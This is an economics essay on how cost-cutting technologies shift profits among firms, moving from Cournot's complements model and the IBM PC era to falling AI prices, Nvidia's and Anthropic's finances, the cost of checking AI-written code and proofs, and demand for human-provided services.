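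His main example is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide. General Electric already sold and serviced medical equipment, and it could take EMI's scanner apart and copy its essential features. EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979, but EMI had lost its lead by then, and another company had to rescue it that year. EMI left the scanner business two years later.

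Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff put complements at the centre of business strategy in their 1996 book *Co-opetition*. Their 2024 paper defines two products as complements if a customer would pay at least as much for both together as the total they would pay for each alone. A firm wants its complements to be good and cheap, and their sellers to have little power to raise prices.

The French economist Augustin Cournot had worked out why in 1838. Suppose a computer needs an operating system and a processor, and neither is useful alone. Buyers take 300 computers a day if both parts sell for what they cost to make, and one fewer for each dollar added to the combined price. If each part is sold by a different firm, with no competitors, each firm earns the most by adding $100 when the other does the same. The table compares this case with those where anyone can make processors, and where anyone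 can make either part.

| Who makes the parts | Price above cost | Computers sold | Profit on operating systems | Profit on processors | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm for each | $200 | 100 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| One software firm, many processor firms | $150 | 150 | $22,500 | $0 | $11,250 |
| Many firms for both | $0 | 300 | $0 | $0 | $45,000 |

Competition between processor makers more than doubles the software firm's profit. The firm gains without improving its product, because it no longer has to share the profit with another monopolist. Buyers also gain, because two monopolists setting prices separately charge more in total than one would.

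*Competing Complements* (Casadesus-Masanell, Nalebuff and Yoffie, 2007) models an exception, in which Microsoft can earn less when Intel has a rival, AMD, than it would if AMD did not exist. This can happen when customers think Intel's processors are much better than AMD's. Microsoft has a reason to sell Windows cheaply at first because it also earns money from later upgrades, and Intel can take advantage of that low price by charging more for its processors.

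Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that when standard parts remove the profit at one stage of production, a chance to earn it with a proprietary product usually appears at an adjacent stage. Every's *Finding Power* traces this idea to his book *The Innovator's Solution*, which called it the law of conservation of attractive profits.

Christensen explained part of the reasoning in a 2004 talk transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014). While computers are too slow for their users, a firm that designs all the parts together has an advantage, because fixed rules for connecting parts would limit its engineers. Once computers are faster than most users need, makers can build them from standard parts, and the profit moves to whoever makes the parts that still limit performance. But profit is not literally conserved. In the last row of the table, no profit remains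 at either stage, and buyers get the whole gain.

In 2002 Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft product manager, turned the argument into advice, writing in an essay quoted in *Laws of Tech* that "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements". This means creating so much competition among the complements' makers that prices fall close to cost. He used the idea to explain why companies paid programmers to write software and then gave it away. IBM, for example, was moving into consulting, and customers who got their software free would have more money to spend on consultants.

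### How the IBM PC enriched Microsoft and Intel

According to Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden in *Skate to Where the Money Will Be*, IBM had 70 per cent of the market for mainframes, the large computers that businesses used, and 95 per cent of that market's profits when it decided to buy in the operating system and processor for its PC. The designers had one year to finish the PC. They used an Intel processor, a Microsoft operating system and mostly standard parts, and IBM published a manual explaining how everything connected. IBM wrote one small built-in program itself, but this was fairly simple work.

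Spolsky thought IBM published the manual so that other firms would make cheap accessories for the PC. Other firms did make them, but the deadline may better explain why the PC was built from standard parts. Teece writes that the designers had only a year and could do little else.

By the end of 1984 IBM had sold more than 500,000 PCs. Microsoft had taken care not to give IBM an exclusive licence, so it could sell the same operating system to Compaq and hundreds of other companies that copied the machine. The copies competed on price, and each one needed an operating system.

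IBM's choice of an Intel processor gave Intel a huge market, but Intel also needed to keep other firms out of it. Computer makers usually insisted on a second supplier, and from 1976 Intel shared its designs with AMD. Intel stopped sharing them in 1985, and the two companies spent a decade in court before AMD won rights to part of the design of an important Intel processor.

Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues report that in most years of the 1990s, Microsoft and Intel together earned more than the entire PC industry. In 2004 the two earned over $15 billion in net profit, while the three largest PC makers, Dell, HP and IBM, made about $2.5 billion from PCs. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since the $15 billion includes profit from everything Microsoft and Intel sold. But IBM lost over $1 billion on PCs in 1998 and another $965 million between 2001 and 2004.

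Brandenburger and Nalebuff add that from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, Intel and Microsoft made roughly equal profits on each PC sold. This resembles the equal split in the first row of the table. But Cournot's model predicts equal profits over the whole life of a PC, not just on its sale, and Microsoft could go on selling upgrades and other software to the PC's owner.

Chip History's *Why the Giant Computer Companies were Gobbled Up* offers a different explanation for IBM's decline. In the early 1980s, engineers could fit so many circuits on one chip that the valuable design work moved from circuit boards to chips. IBM's business had depended on chips making up less than 15 per cent of a computer's value. If this is right, chip makers would have gained even if IBM had kept its design secret. This explanation accounts for Intel's profits better than for Microsoft's.

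### Suppliers that earned little

A PC also needs a hard drive, a screen and somebody to assemble and sell it, but cheap computers did not enrich all the companies involved. The next table shows how some of the companies behind HP's 2005 notebook fared. Return on assets is a company's yearly net profit as a percentage of the value of everything it owns.

| Company | Role | Operating margin | Return on assets |
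|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | operating system | 36.6% | 17.3% |
| Intel | processor | 31.1% | 17.9% |
| Best Buy | shop | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| HP | brand and overall design | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| Fujitsu | hard drive | 3.8% | 1.8% |
| Four Taiwanese firms (average) | assembly | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Four wholesalers (average) | distribution | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| ATI | graphics chip | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Leading electronics firms had an average operating margin of 11.5 per cent and an average return on assets of 5.2 per cent in 2004. Only Microsoft and Intel were far above both averages. HP's notebook needed a hard drive as well as Microsoft's software and Intel's chips, but several companies made good hard drives, so HP could buy from whichever was cheapest.

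The table covers whole companies, some of which made many other things. A low operating margin can also be misleading. Best Buy kept only about 5 cents of each dollar of sales, but it sold its inventory quickly and earned a good return on its assets. Even so, the figures for assemblers and wholesalers are averages of firms that did much the same work, and neither group did well.

HP sold the notebook to distributors for an estimated $1,189 and paid about $856 for its parts and assembly. The difference of $333 had to cover research, marketing and other overheads.

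### How much of the gain do innovators keep?

Comparing companies shows how they divide the profit, but not how much buyers gain. In a 2004 working paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus, who also measured the price of light, estimated that innovators across the whole economy kept about 2.2 per cent of the total gains from their innovations.

Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first keep about 7 per cent of the gain from better methods, and judged that this share shrinks by about 20 per cent a year as others copy them. He used figures for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. When productivity grows quickly, profits should rise if firms keep part of what they save, but prices fall instead if competition passes the savings on.

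Suppose an innovation saves $100 a year for ever. The innovator gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and 75 cents in the eleventh, while buyers get the rest. To compare the two streams of money, economists count a dollar received later as worth less than a dollar today. If α is the share the innovator keeps at first, λ the yearly rate at which it shrinks and r the yearly discount on future money, then

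innovator's share of the total gain = α × r ÷ (r + λ)

With a discount rate of 9 per cent, innovators' share of the total is 0.07 × 0.09 ÷ 0.29, or 2.2 per cent. The share stays low even under quite different assumptions. If innovators kept 20 per cent at first instead of 7, it would be only about 6 per cent.

Society pays more than the $2.20 for every $100 of benefit from innovation that Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) inferred from Nordhaus's estimate. The estimate counts only profit above the normal return on investment, but buyers also cover researchers' salaries and an ordinary return on the money spent on research. These payments make it less puzzling that firms innovate for such a small share of the benefit, although Nordhaus suggested that many innovators are too optimistic about their chances.

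The estimate also attributes all measured productivity growth to innovators, though some of it came from public research and better education. Counting only what firms invented would make their share larger. But official statistics miss many improvements, as Nordhaus found with light, and counting those would make it smaller.

His data end in 2001, and profits may have changed since. In 2020, Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that in 2016 the average American listed company charged 61 per cent more than the cost of producing one more unit, up from 21 per cent in 1980. Other economists find a much smaller rise when they include marketing and management in the cost.

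Even if producers kept several times the share Nordhaus estimated, most of the gain would still go to buyers. This is consistent with the history of the PC, where Microsoft and Intel received a very large part of the industry's profit, because profit can be a small part of the total benefit. Profit often concentrates in a few firms, but on average most of the total value does not. Buyers sometimes get much less than average, as in the example of the two monopolists, where they got only a fifth of the total gain.

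### Did the theories predict the winners?

*How to Drive Value Your Way* (Jacobides and MacDuffie, 2013) notes that the PC has become a template for how industries change. A theory built around a famous case will fit that case, so predictions made before the outcome are better evidence.

In a revised version of his article, presented in 1986, Teece thought IBM's return on the PC "must surely have been attractive", and quoted someone in the industry as saying that the profit and the power were in distribution. By 2005, distributors were among the least profitable companies in the table. Teece also doubted that American firms could succeed for long by designing products and leaving others to make them, since the profit would go to the cheapest manufacturers. But Apple had Taiwanese firms assemble the iPod and earned an operating margin of 11.8 per cent in 2005, while its main assembler earned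 3.1 per cent.

In hindsight, the theory can explain Apple's success, because Apple wrote the iPod's software itself and so kept control of an important complement. But someone applying the theory in 1986 would have had to know that software would be harder to copy than manufacturing. Dedrick and colleagues call theories of this kind "prescriptive rather than predictive" and use them only to interpret their data.

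Several of Christensen's many forecasts failed, including that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging and that 1.8-inch disk drives would displace 2.5-inch ones. These forecasts were about cheap products overtaking better ones, not about where profits would move, but both ideas depend on the assumption that established firms improve their products beyond what customers need. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a survey of experts on 77 of Christensen's own examples. In 60 of them, the experts did not think established firms had done this or were likely to.

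Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* gives another reason for doubt. Companies buying equipment may stop paying for quality they can't use, but consumers also care about qualities that are hard to measure, such as how pleasant a product is to use. So a firm that designs the whole product can stay ahead for much longer.

Spolsky's argument fits one case better. In 2002 he warned that Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, was helping to make both software and hardware cheap and would have nothing left to sell at a good price. Sun declined, and Oracle bought it in 2010. Sun also had other problems, including the collapse of many of its internet customers, so its decline supports his argument only modestly.

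The theory of complements is better at predicting what firms will do than which of them will succeed. It implies that Intel should want plenty of cheap products that make people buy faster computers. Gawer and Henderson, in *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*, found that Intel invested heavily in such products and encouraged others to make them. Intel also supported Linux, a free rival to Windows, while Microsoft supported Intel's rival AMD, each trying to create competition in the other's market. Cournot's model explains why both companies would do this, but it can't predict which would succeed.

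## What has AI made cheap so far, and where has the money gone?

The price of AI has fallen faster than the prices of cloth, nails or light did, though estimates of the speed differ enormously. In January 2025 OpenAI released a model in its o3 series that could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the fall at 725-fold. The steepest drop in Harley's cotton prices was about sevenfold over ten years, for the finest yarn.

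The price in that example fell about 80-fold a year, which is faster than usual. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that prices fell by an average of about 13-fold a year since 2023 across five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. The price of a given score falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up.

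Other researchers have found different rates of decline. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a fall of five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The consultancy CatalystNeuro, in *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, used cost measurements from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found a thirtyfold fall in the year to August 2026. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per token fell by only about 40 per cent a year. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word, and AI companies charge for each one that a model reads or writes.

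| What the estimate follows | Source | Times cheaper after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a new score | Roodman and Bye | 75 |
| Cheapest way to reach a two-year-old score | Roodman and Bye | 4.7 |
| Cost of reaching a given score, best-value models | Gundlach and colleagues | 5–10 |
| Cost per task at a given level | CatalystNeuro | 30 |
| List price per token at a given capability | Zhu | 1.7 |
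| List price per token of the same model | Zhu | 1.07 |

The last row shows that companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. AI gets cheaper mainly because new models do more for about the same price. Zhu's other estimate accounts for this, but it covers all models on sale, whereas Roodman tracks only the cheapest model that reaches each score, so one very cheap new model can change Roodman's result immediately and barely affect Zhu's. Measuring price per token also leaves out the saving when a model needs fewer tokens to answer a question.

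Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, although its margin of error for those months is wide. Zhu also could not establish a fall in the price per completed task. The data for that result covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's figures, so it doesn't contradict Roodman's.

All these estimates rely on benchmarks, which can overstate the abilities of cheap models. Zhu found signs that some models had been trained on benchmark questions. Companies also make small models by training them to imitate large ones, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that such models may do better on benchmarks than on other work. The price of useful work has therefore probably fallen by less than the estimates suggest.

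Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that part of the fall in prices could be a subsidy, because investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss. Gundlach and colleagues have some evidence against this. They estimated a separate trend for open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Their prices fell only slightly more slowly than those of other models. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall each year to better methods.

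### Why bills rise while prices fall

A customer's spending on AI equals the price per token times the number of tokens per task times the number of tasks. The cost of a task can therefore fall even as the price per token rises. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score. According to Epoch AI, the cost fell about threefold, which means that each token of the newer model cost roughly three times as much.

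New kinds of work can raise spending much more. In the next table, a hypothetical customer asks short questions in the first year. In the second year, questions become cheaper, and the customer also starts using an agent, a model that works through a long task in many steps.

| | Price per million tokens | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Tasks | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, year 1 | $10 | 10,000 | $0.10 | 1,000 | $100 |
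| Questions, year 2 | $5 | 4,000 | $0.02 | 3,000 | $60 |
| Agent tasks, year 2 | $5 | 2,000,000 | $10 | 100 | $1,000 |

A question now costs 80 per cent less, but the customer's bill is more than ten times as high. The average cost of a task has also risen, from 10 cents to 34, because the customer now pays for some tasks that no model could do in the first year.

Real customers have moved in this direction. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, says an agent may take 20 to 100 turns to complete one task. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models on a benchmark rose threefold to 18-fold a year, while reaching a fixed score became much cheaper.

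Most tokens still come from cheap models, at least on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. In one week of August 2026, six models handled 80 per cent of its tokens at an average of 50 cents per million, according to an investor's blog post, *model release exhaustion*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $20. Most of the spending could still go to expensive models. If the other 20 per cent of tokens had all cost $20 per million, they would have brought in 91 per cent of the money.

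The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a dollar buys 49 per cent more performance each year. These figures imply that total spending on chips is growing by about two-thirds a year. AI is therefore at the stage artificial light reached in the first half of the nineteenth century, when the price fell and people spent a larger share of their income on it. AI has not yet reached the second step of the popular argument, in which the cheap good takes a smaller share of spending.

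### Chips and memory

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train and run AI models, has received more of this money as profit than any other company discussed here. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, up 103 per cent from a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres. Its net profit was $65.3 billion, or 56 cents of every dollar of sales, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). By comparison, Intel, one of the two big winners from the personal computer, made an operating profit of 31 cents on every dollar of sales in 2005, before tax.

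Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8 per cent, so the chips and other products it sold cost about $29 billion to produce. If competition had forced the margin down to 50 per cent, customers would have paid about $58 billion for the same goods and saved $57 billion in one quarter. Some of Nvidia's profit is a return on years of research, but most of it looks like scarcity rent.

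Nvidia's new competitors include Google, which designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the combined computing power of those shipped the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Nvidia's sales still rose by 20 per cent in its own latest quarter, so demand was growing fast enough for both. That growth also helps explain why renting an H100, one of Nvidia's older chips, became more expensive while better chips were arriving.

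Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 per cent next quarter (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). This is weak evidence that rivals are forcing its prices down, because it is only one forecast and starting production of a new chip also raises costs. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter just reported, and it would still owe that money if customers stopped ordering.

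AI chips also need fast memory. SK Hynix, the Korean company that supplied memory for the iPod when it was called Hynix, is one of three large makers. It reported an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023 and an operating profit of 47.2 trillion won, almost half its revenue, in 2025. Memory makers have gone through such cycles for decades. A shortage raises prices, the makers build factories, and the new supply brings prices down. Unless AI has ended that pattern, these profits come from a temporary shortage, though it could last for years because new factories take that long to build.

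### Data centres and electricity

The companies that buy the chips also need buildings and power. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), who work in business and investment, argue in *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it* that AI has made output cheap and moved the profit to whoever controls computing power and energy. They report that data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and could nearly double their use to about 950 terawatt-hours by 2030. Grid connections, gas turbines and transformers are all in short supply.

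A rough calculation shows how much a data centre's owner might pay for power. A site that uses one gigawatt all year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour spends about $526 million on electricity. Suppose it holds $30 billion of chips. If a dollar buys 49 per cent more performance every year, chips that sit idle for a year lose about a third of their value, or about $10 billion. The owner could pay 19 times the normal electricity bill to avoid a year's delay and still come out slightly ahead.

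The owner of a site with a working grid connection could therefore collect a large scarcity rent, like the owner of the dam beside the aluminium smelter. But Candelon and colleagues give figures for electricity demand, not power companies' profits, so they have not shown that energy suppliers receive the money. Regulators set many electricity prices, and where they do, a shortage may lengthen the queue for connections without raising the price.

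The shortage of data centre buildings should be easier to end. Epoch AI estimates that companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years, so the scarcity rent on a finished one could disappear within a few years, unless power lines and turbines take longer to arrive.

The technology companies that own most data centres are investing ahead of demand. Candelon and colleagues put the capital spending of the largest five at over $400 billion in 2025, with a 75 per cent rise expected in 2026, to about $700 billion. Nvidia and the builders count this spending as income now. The owners will find out later whether customers pay enough to cover it, and by then the chips will be worth much less.

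### Companies that make the models

Anthropic filed its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. The filing showed revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Nvidia's profit in one quarter was four times that revenue.

The loss is misleading because, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it arose from money Anthropic had borrowed through notes linked to its share value. When the shares rose in value, the company had to record a larger debt, although no money had left its accounts. In the first half of 2026 it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. It had raised $141 billion over its history and still had $131 billion.

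The filing also bears on Lehr's objection that AI is cheap because investors subsidise it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Anthropic's quarterly revenue now exceeds its computing costs. Anthropic is only one company, and it also has to pay staff, but it does not appear to be selling its models below the cost of running them.

Anthropic seems to earn a scarcity rent, since it can charge $20 per million tokens while other companies sell models with about three-quarters of the measured performance for 50 cents. But its advantage doesn't last long. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) found that the cheapest class of models now matches the best model of three months earlier on most tests of agents and professional work. A model developer therefore has to replace its best product every few months to keep its prices up, whereas Arkwright's patents kept competitors out of cotton spinning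 for years.

Anthropic's spending commitments depend on continued growth. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, refers to a "$441 billion asterisk" beside the company's results, while Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing at roughly $800 billion. The two figures evidently cover different things. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, $800 billion would last 20 years. But this spending has been growing fourfold a year. If that continued, Anthropic would spend $160 billion in the next year and $640 billion in the year after, using up the $800 billion in two years.

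A slowdown in growth would leave Anthropic with far more computing power than it needed. Mowshowitz notes that its growth slowed in the third quarter, though he thinks it has probably picked up again. Like Anthropic, the Salt Union took on fixed obligations in a market that others could enter, promising payments it could make only if the price of salt stayed high. Anthropic is in a better position because its sales are growing.

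### Applications and the firms that use AI

Many companies buy tokens and sell a finished service, such as a coding assistant or a tool for lawyers. Few of them publish accounts, so there is little evidence about their profits. They are in a similar position to the PC makers, who bought their most important parts from Microsoft and Intel. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with their own customers by selling the coding agents Claude Code and Codex.

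Application companies can also lose money on their heaviest users. If a service charges $20 a month and pays $5 per million tokens, a customer who uses a million tokens leaves it $15 for everything else. A customer who runs agents and uses ten million tokens costs it $50. The company can switch some of this work to cheaper models, but so can its rivals. Unless it has something they cannot copy, such as years of a customer's records, competition will probably force it to pass most of the saving on to buyers.

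Businesses outside the AI industry report little extra profit from AI so far. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

This could mean that AI has not yet helped most companies much, or that competition has passed the benefit on to customers. The latter happened in cotton, where spinning mills earned ordinary returns while yarn became at least five times cheaper. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the gains also fits this second explanation. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether the prices of products made with AI have fallen, which a survey about profits doesn't measure.

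Some people whose work AI replaced have clearly lost income. Candelon and colleagues describe a study of more than three million job postings on a freelancing website. Within months of ChatGPT's release, demand for translation into Western European languages fell by about 30 per cent, and demand for the most routine writing fell by half. Like the hand spinners, these freelancers did work that a machine could now do. Candelon and colleagues also report that freelancers whose skills complement AI earn around 40 per cent more than others. The skills may not be the cause, since the people who acquired them may already have been earning more.

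### Cheap code and expensive checking

Programmers have to review new code, test it and maintain it for years, so making code cheaper to write does not automatically make software cheap. Suppose a team spends 40 per cent of its time writing code and 60 per cent reviewing, testing and maintaining it. If AI wrote the code instantly, the team could produce at most 67 per cent more software. If the AI's code also took 50 per cent longer to review, test and maintain, the gain would shrink to 11 per cent.

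Demand for AI coding has grown very quickly where people have easy access to it. According to Epoch AI, the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. Models have also become much better at coding. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* finds that their odds of success on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether they can fix known faults in real programs, have grown 5.8-fold a year. At that rate, if one year's models fixed half the faults, the next year's would fix about 85 per cent.

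Finishing work in a real project is harder than passing a benchmark. In 2025 the research group METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and spent about 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up its work.

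The programmers were using tools from early 2025, which are now far out of date. METR said in February 2026 that newer tools probably did save time, but it was struggling to measure how much because many programmers refused to do certain tasks without AI.

In the 2024 report from Google's DORA programme, which surveys software teams, a 25 per cent increase in AI use was associated with a 7.2 per cent fall in the stability of new software, meaning that releases more often failed or needed urgent repairs. In the 2025 report, teams using more AI now delivered software faster, though still less stably. These are correlations based on what people said about their own teams, so they cannot prove that AI caused the faults.

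PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) calculates the cost of a completed task by multiplying the cost of one attempt by the expected number of attempts, which is 1/p for a model that succeeds with probability p. By this formula, a model at a quarter of the price costs the same per task if it needs four tries and the more expensive model needs one. The PitchBook report says the lower-priced model is no cheaper at three tries, but it would still cost 25% less.

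PitchBook's formula leaves out the person who checks each attempt. With that person included,

cost per accepted change = (cost of tokens + cost of checking) ÷ p

PitchBook's typical agent task uses 72,000 tokens, which cost $1.44 at $20 per million tokens and about 4 cents at 50 cents per million. The table assumes that an engineer who earns $60 an hour spends half an hour checking each attempt.

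| | Tokens | Checking | Share accepted | Cost per accepted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive model | $1.44 | $30 | 50% | $62.88 |
| Cheap model, equally reliable | $0.04 | $30 | 50% | $60.07 |
| Cheap model, less reliable | $0.04 | $30 | 40% | $75.09 |
| Expensive model, code that takes half as long to check | $1.44 | $15 | 50% | $32.88 |

Cutting the price of tokens 40-fold reduces the total cost by less than 5 per cent, and a small loss of reliability more than cancels the saving. Making code quicker to check cuts the cost almost in half. Builders faced the same choice with nail guns, and did well to pay twice as much for a nail that saved labour. PitchBook adds that retries help less than its formula suggests, because a model that misinterprets a task tends to do so again.

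Checking is therefore a scarce complement to AI-written code, as weaving was to machine-made yarn, but there is little evidence that people who check code have had a golden age like the weavers'. The same programmers usually write and review code, so wage statistics don't separate pay for reviewing from pay for writing. The number of reviewers may also grow slowly if people learn to judge code partly by writing it.

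AI already does some of the checking, such as writing tests and reviewing code. This lowers the demand for human reviewers, just as the power loom lowered the demand for hand weavers. An AI reviewer is least useful when it misses the same errors as the model that wrote the code, since its review then adds little more than a second attempt by that model would.

### Cheap proofs

AI has made output plentiful in mathematics too. In April 2026, 4 per cent of new mathematics papers posted online acknowledged using AI. By August, 25 per cent did, and 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial part of the research, according to Epoch AI. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* put the share disclosing AI contributions at about half by late November. Mathematicians may have become more willing to mention AI, but such a fast rise must also reflect more use.

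That September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Solving a hard problem used to be a good proxy because mathematicians usually had to develop new ideas to do it, and then taught those ideas to others. If a machine supplies the proof, mathematicians can get the answer without gaining that understanding.

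Papers also need referees, other mathematicians who check a proof before a journal publishes it. Journals rarely pay referees, so a shortage of them cannot raise their earnings as the shortage of weavers raised weavers' earnings. Instead, authors wait longer. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers a month and has just enough referees to check them. If submissions rise to 125 a month and the number of referees stays the same, the journal will have a backlog of 300 papers after a year, which would take its referees three months to check.

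The figures on AI use do not show how close real journals are to this, because they count papers that mention AI, many of which would have existed anyway. Using AI to tidy a paper's writing may even make it quicker to referee. The strain should be worst where AI lets people produce long proofs that they have not fully checked, since referees then have to do work that authors used to do.

Higher pay might attract more referees, but only slowly, because learning to check proofs in a specialised field can take years. Software is a faster way to get more proofs checked. Programs called proof assistants can check every step of a proof once someone has written it in a formal language, and AI can help with that translation. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original theorem.

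That automates most of the work of a referee whose job is to find errors. It leaves the main task undone by the medallists' standard, because a proof assistant can certify a proof that nobody understands. AI may also help mathematicians understand its proofs by explaining them, but they still need time to study them, and more proofs leave less time for each.

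## What would stay scarce if machines could make almost everything?

AI already writes code and proofs faster than people can check them. Machines may eventually do the checking too, along with most other work. Economists have suggested several things that would still be scarce in that case: human company, land, energy, computing power, high rank, attention and trustworthy checking. The income from a scarce thing goes to whoever owns it.

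### The relational sector

Imas writes that before factories, people usually knew the weaver who made their shirt and the baker who made their bread. Most phone buyers neither know nor care who assembled their phone. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value still depends partly on being provided by a human, including teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and handmade goods.

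Imas expects AI to enlarge this sector mainly by making people richer. He argues that relational goods have a high income elasticity because part of their appeal is that other people want them and can't get them. People can eat only so much, but someone who enjoys being ahead of others can always want to be further ahead.

He acknowledges that workers' total share of income could shrink even while this sector grows, though he does not expect it to reach zero. Suppose relational goods grow from 20 to 40 per cent of spending, and workers always receive 80 per cent of what people spend on them. If workers' share of all other spending falls from 55 to 10 per cent, their share of total income falls from 60 to 38 per cent.

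American household budgets give him some support. In the government's 2022 spending survey, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and Imas reports much larger ratios for in-person dining, entertainment and education. If the ratio for restaurants were six, rich households would be spending a 40 per cent larger share of their budgets on restaurants than poor ones. But these categories measure demand for human contact only roughly. Entertainment includes televisions, and the poorest fifth includes many retired people, who have little reason to pay for education.

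Imas's main business example is Starbucks, which automated more of its work and ran its shops with fewer staff, then decided this had been a mistake. It has since hired more baristas per shop and brought back ceramic cups, better seats and handwritten notes on cups. Sales at established shops rose 4 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Starbucks' Big Sales Beat Stokes Confidence in Turnaround* (2026).

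But customers may have wanted quicker service more than human warmth. Fortune (2026) credits the recovery to better-trained baristas and more of them, but Starbucks was also dealing with complaints about long waits and too few seats. Customers made 3 per cent more purchases but spent only 1 per cent more on each. The company's adjusted operating profit fell by 11 per cent in the same quarter, partly because of the cost of the extra staff, so it is too early to say that the change has paid off.

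### Paying more when others go without

Imas's claim about exclusivity rests on experiments. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, propose that people enjoy owning something more if somebody else wanted it even more and could not have it. In a simplified form of their model,

value to the buyer = v + α × (x − v)

Here v is what the good is worth to the buyer regardless of who else can have it, and x is the most it would be worth to anyone who cannot buy it. The second part is zero if x is below v. The number α measures how much the buyer enjoys the difference between x and v. If α is 0.5, someone who values a print at $4 will pay up to $5 for it when a person who values it at $6 has to go without.

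They tested this in four studies, two in a laboratory and two online.

| Participants | Good on offer | Effect of excluding others at random |
|---|---|---|
| 118, in a laboratory | T-shirts | median offer rose from $2.50 to $5 |
| 274, in a laboratory | one T-shirt per auction | average bid rose by 78 cents |
| 446, online | art prints | average offer rose by 68 cents when three others risked exclusion instead of one |
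| 100, online | art prints | median offer rose from $4 to $6 |

In the first study, groups of four to eight people wrote down the most they would pay for a shirt designed for the experiment. There were enough shirts for everyone. A random draw set the price, and anyone who had offered more bought a shirt at that price, so nobody gained by offering less than the shirt was worth to them. In some groups, the experimenter first rolled a die to pick one to three people who could not buy.

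In the auctions, bids stayed close to their usual level when the experimenter excluded the people who wanted the shirt least. Similarly, the 68-cent rise in the third study came from participants who knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, with no such rise among those who knew that the others wanted it less. These results fit the model better than the idea that people simply take scarcity as a sign of quality.

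About half of the people in the online studies offered more when others might go without, and about a fifth offered less. According to Imas's essay, the median offer nearly doubled in both the first and last studies, but Imas and Madarász report that it rose by half in the last one.

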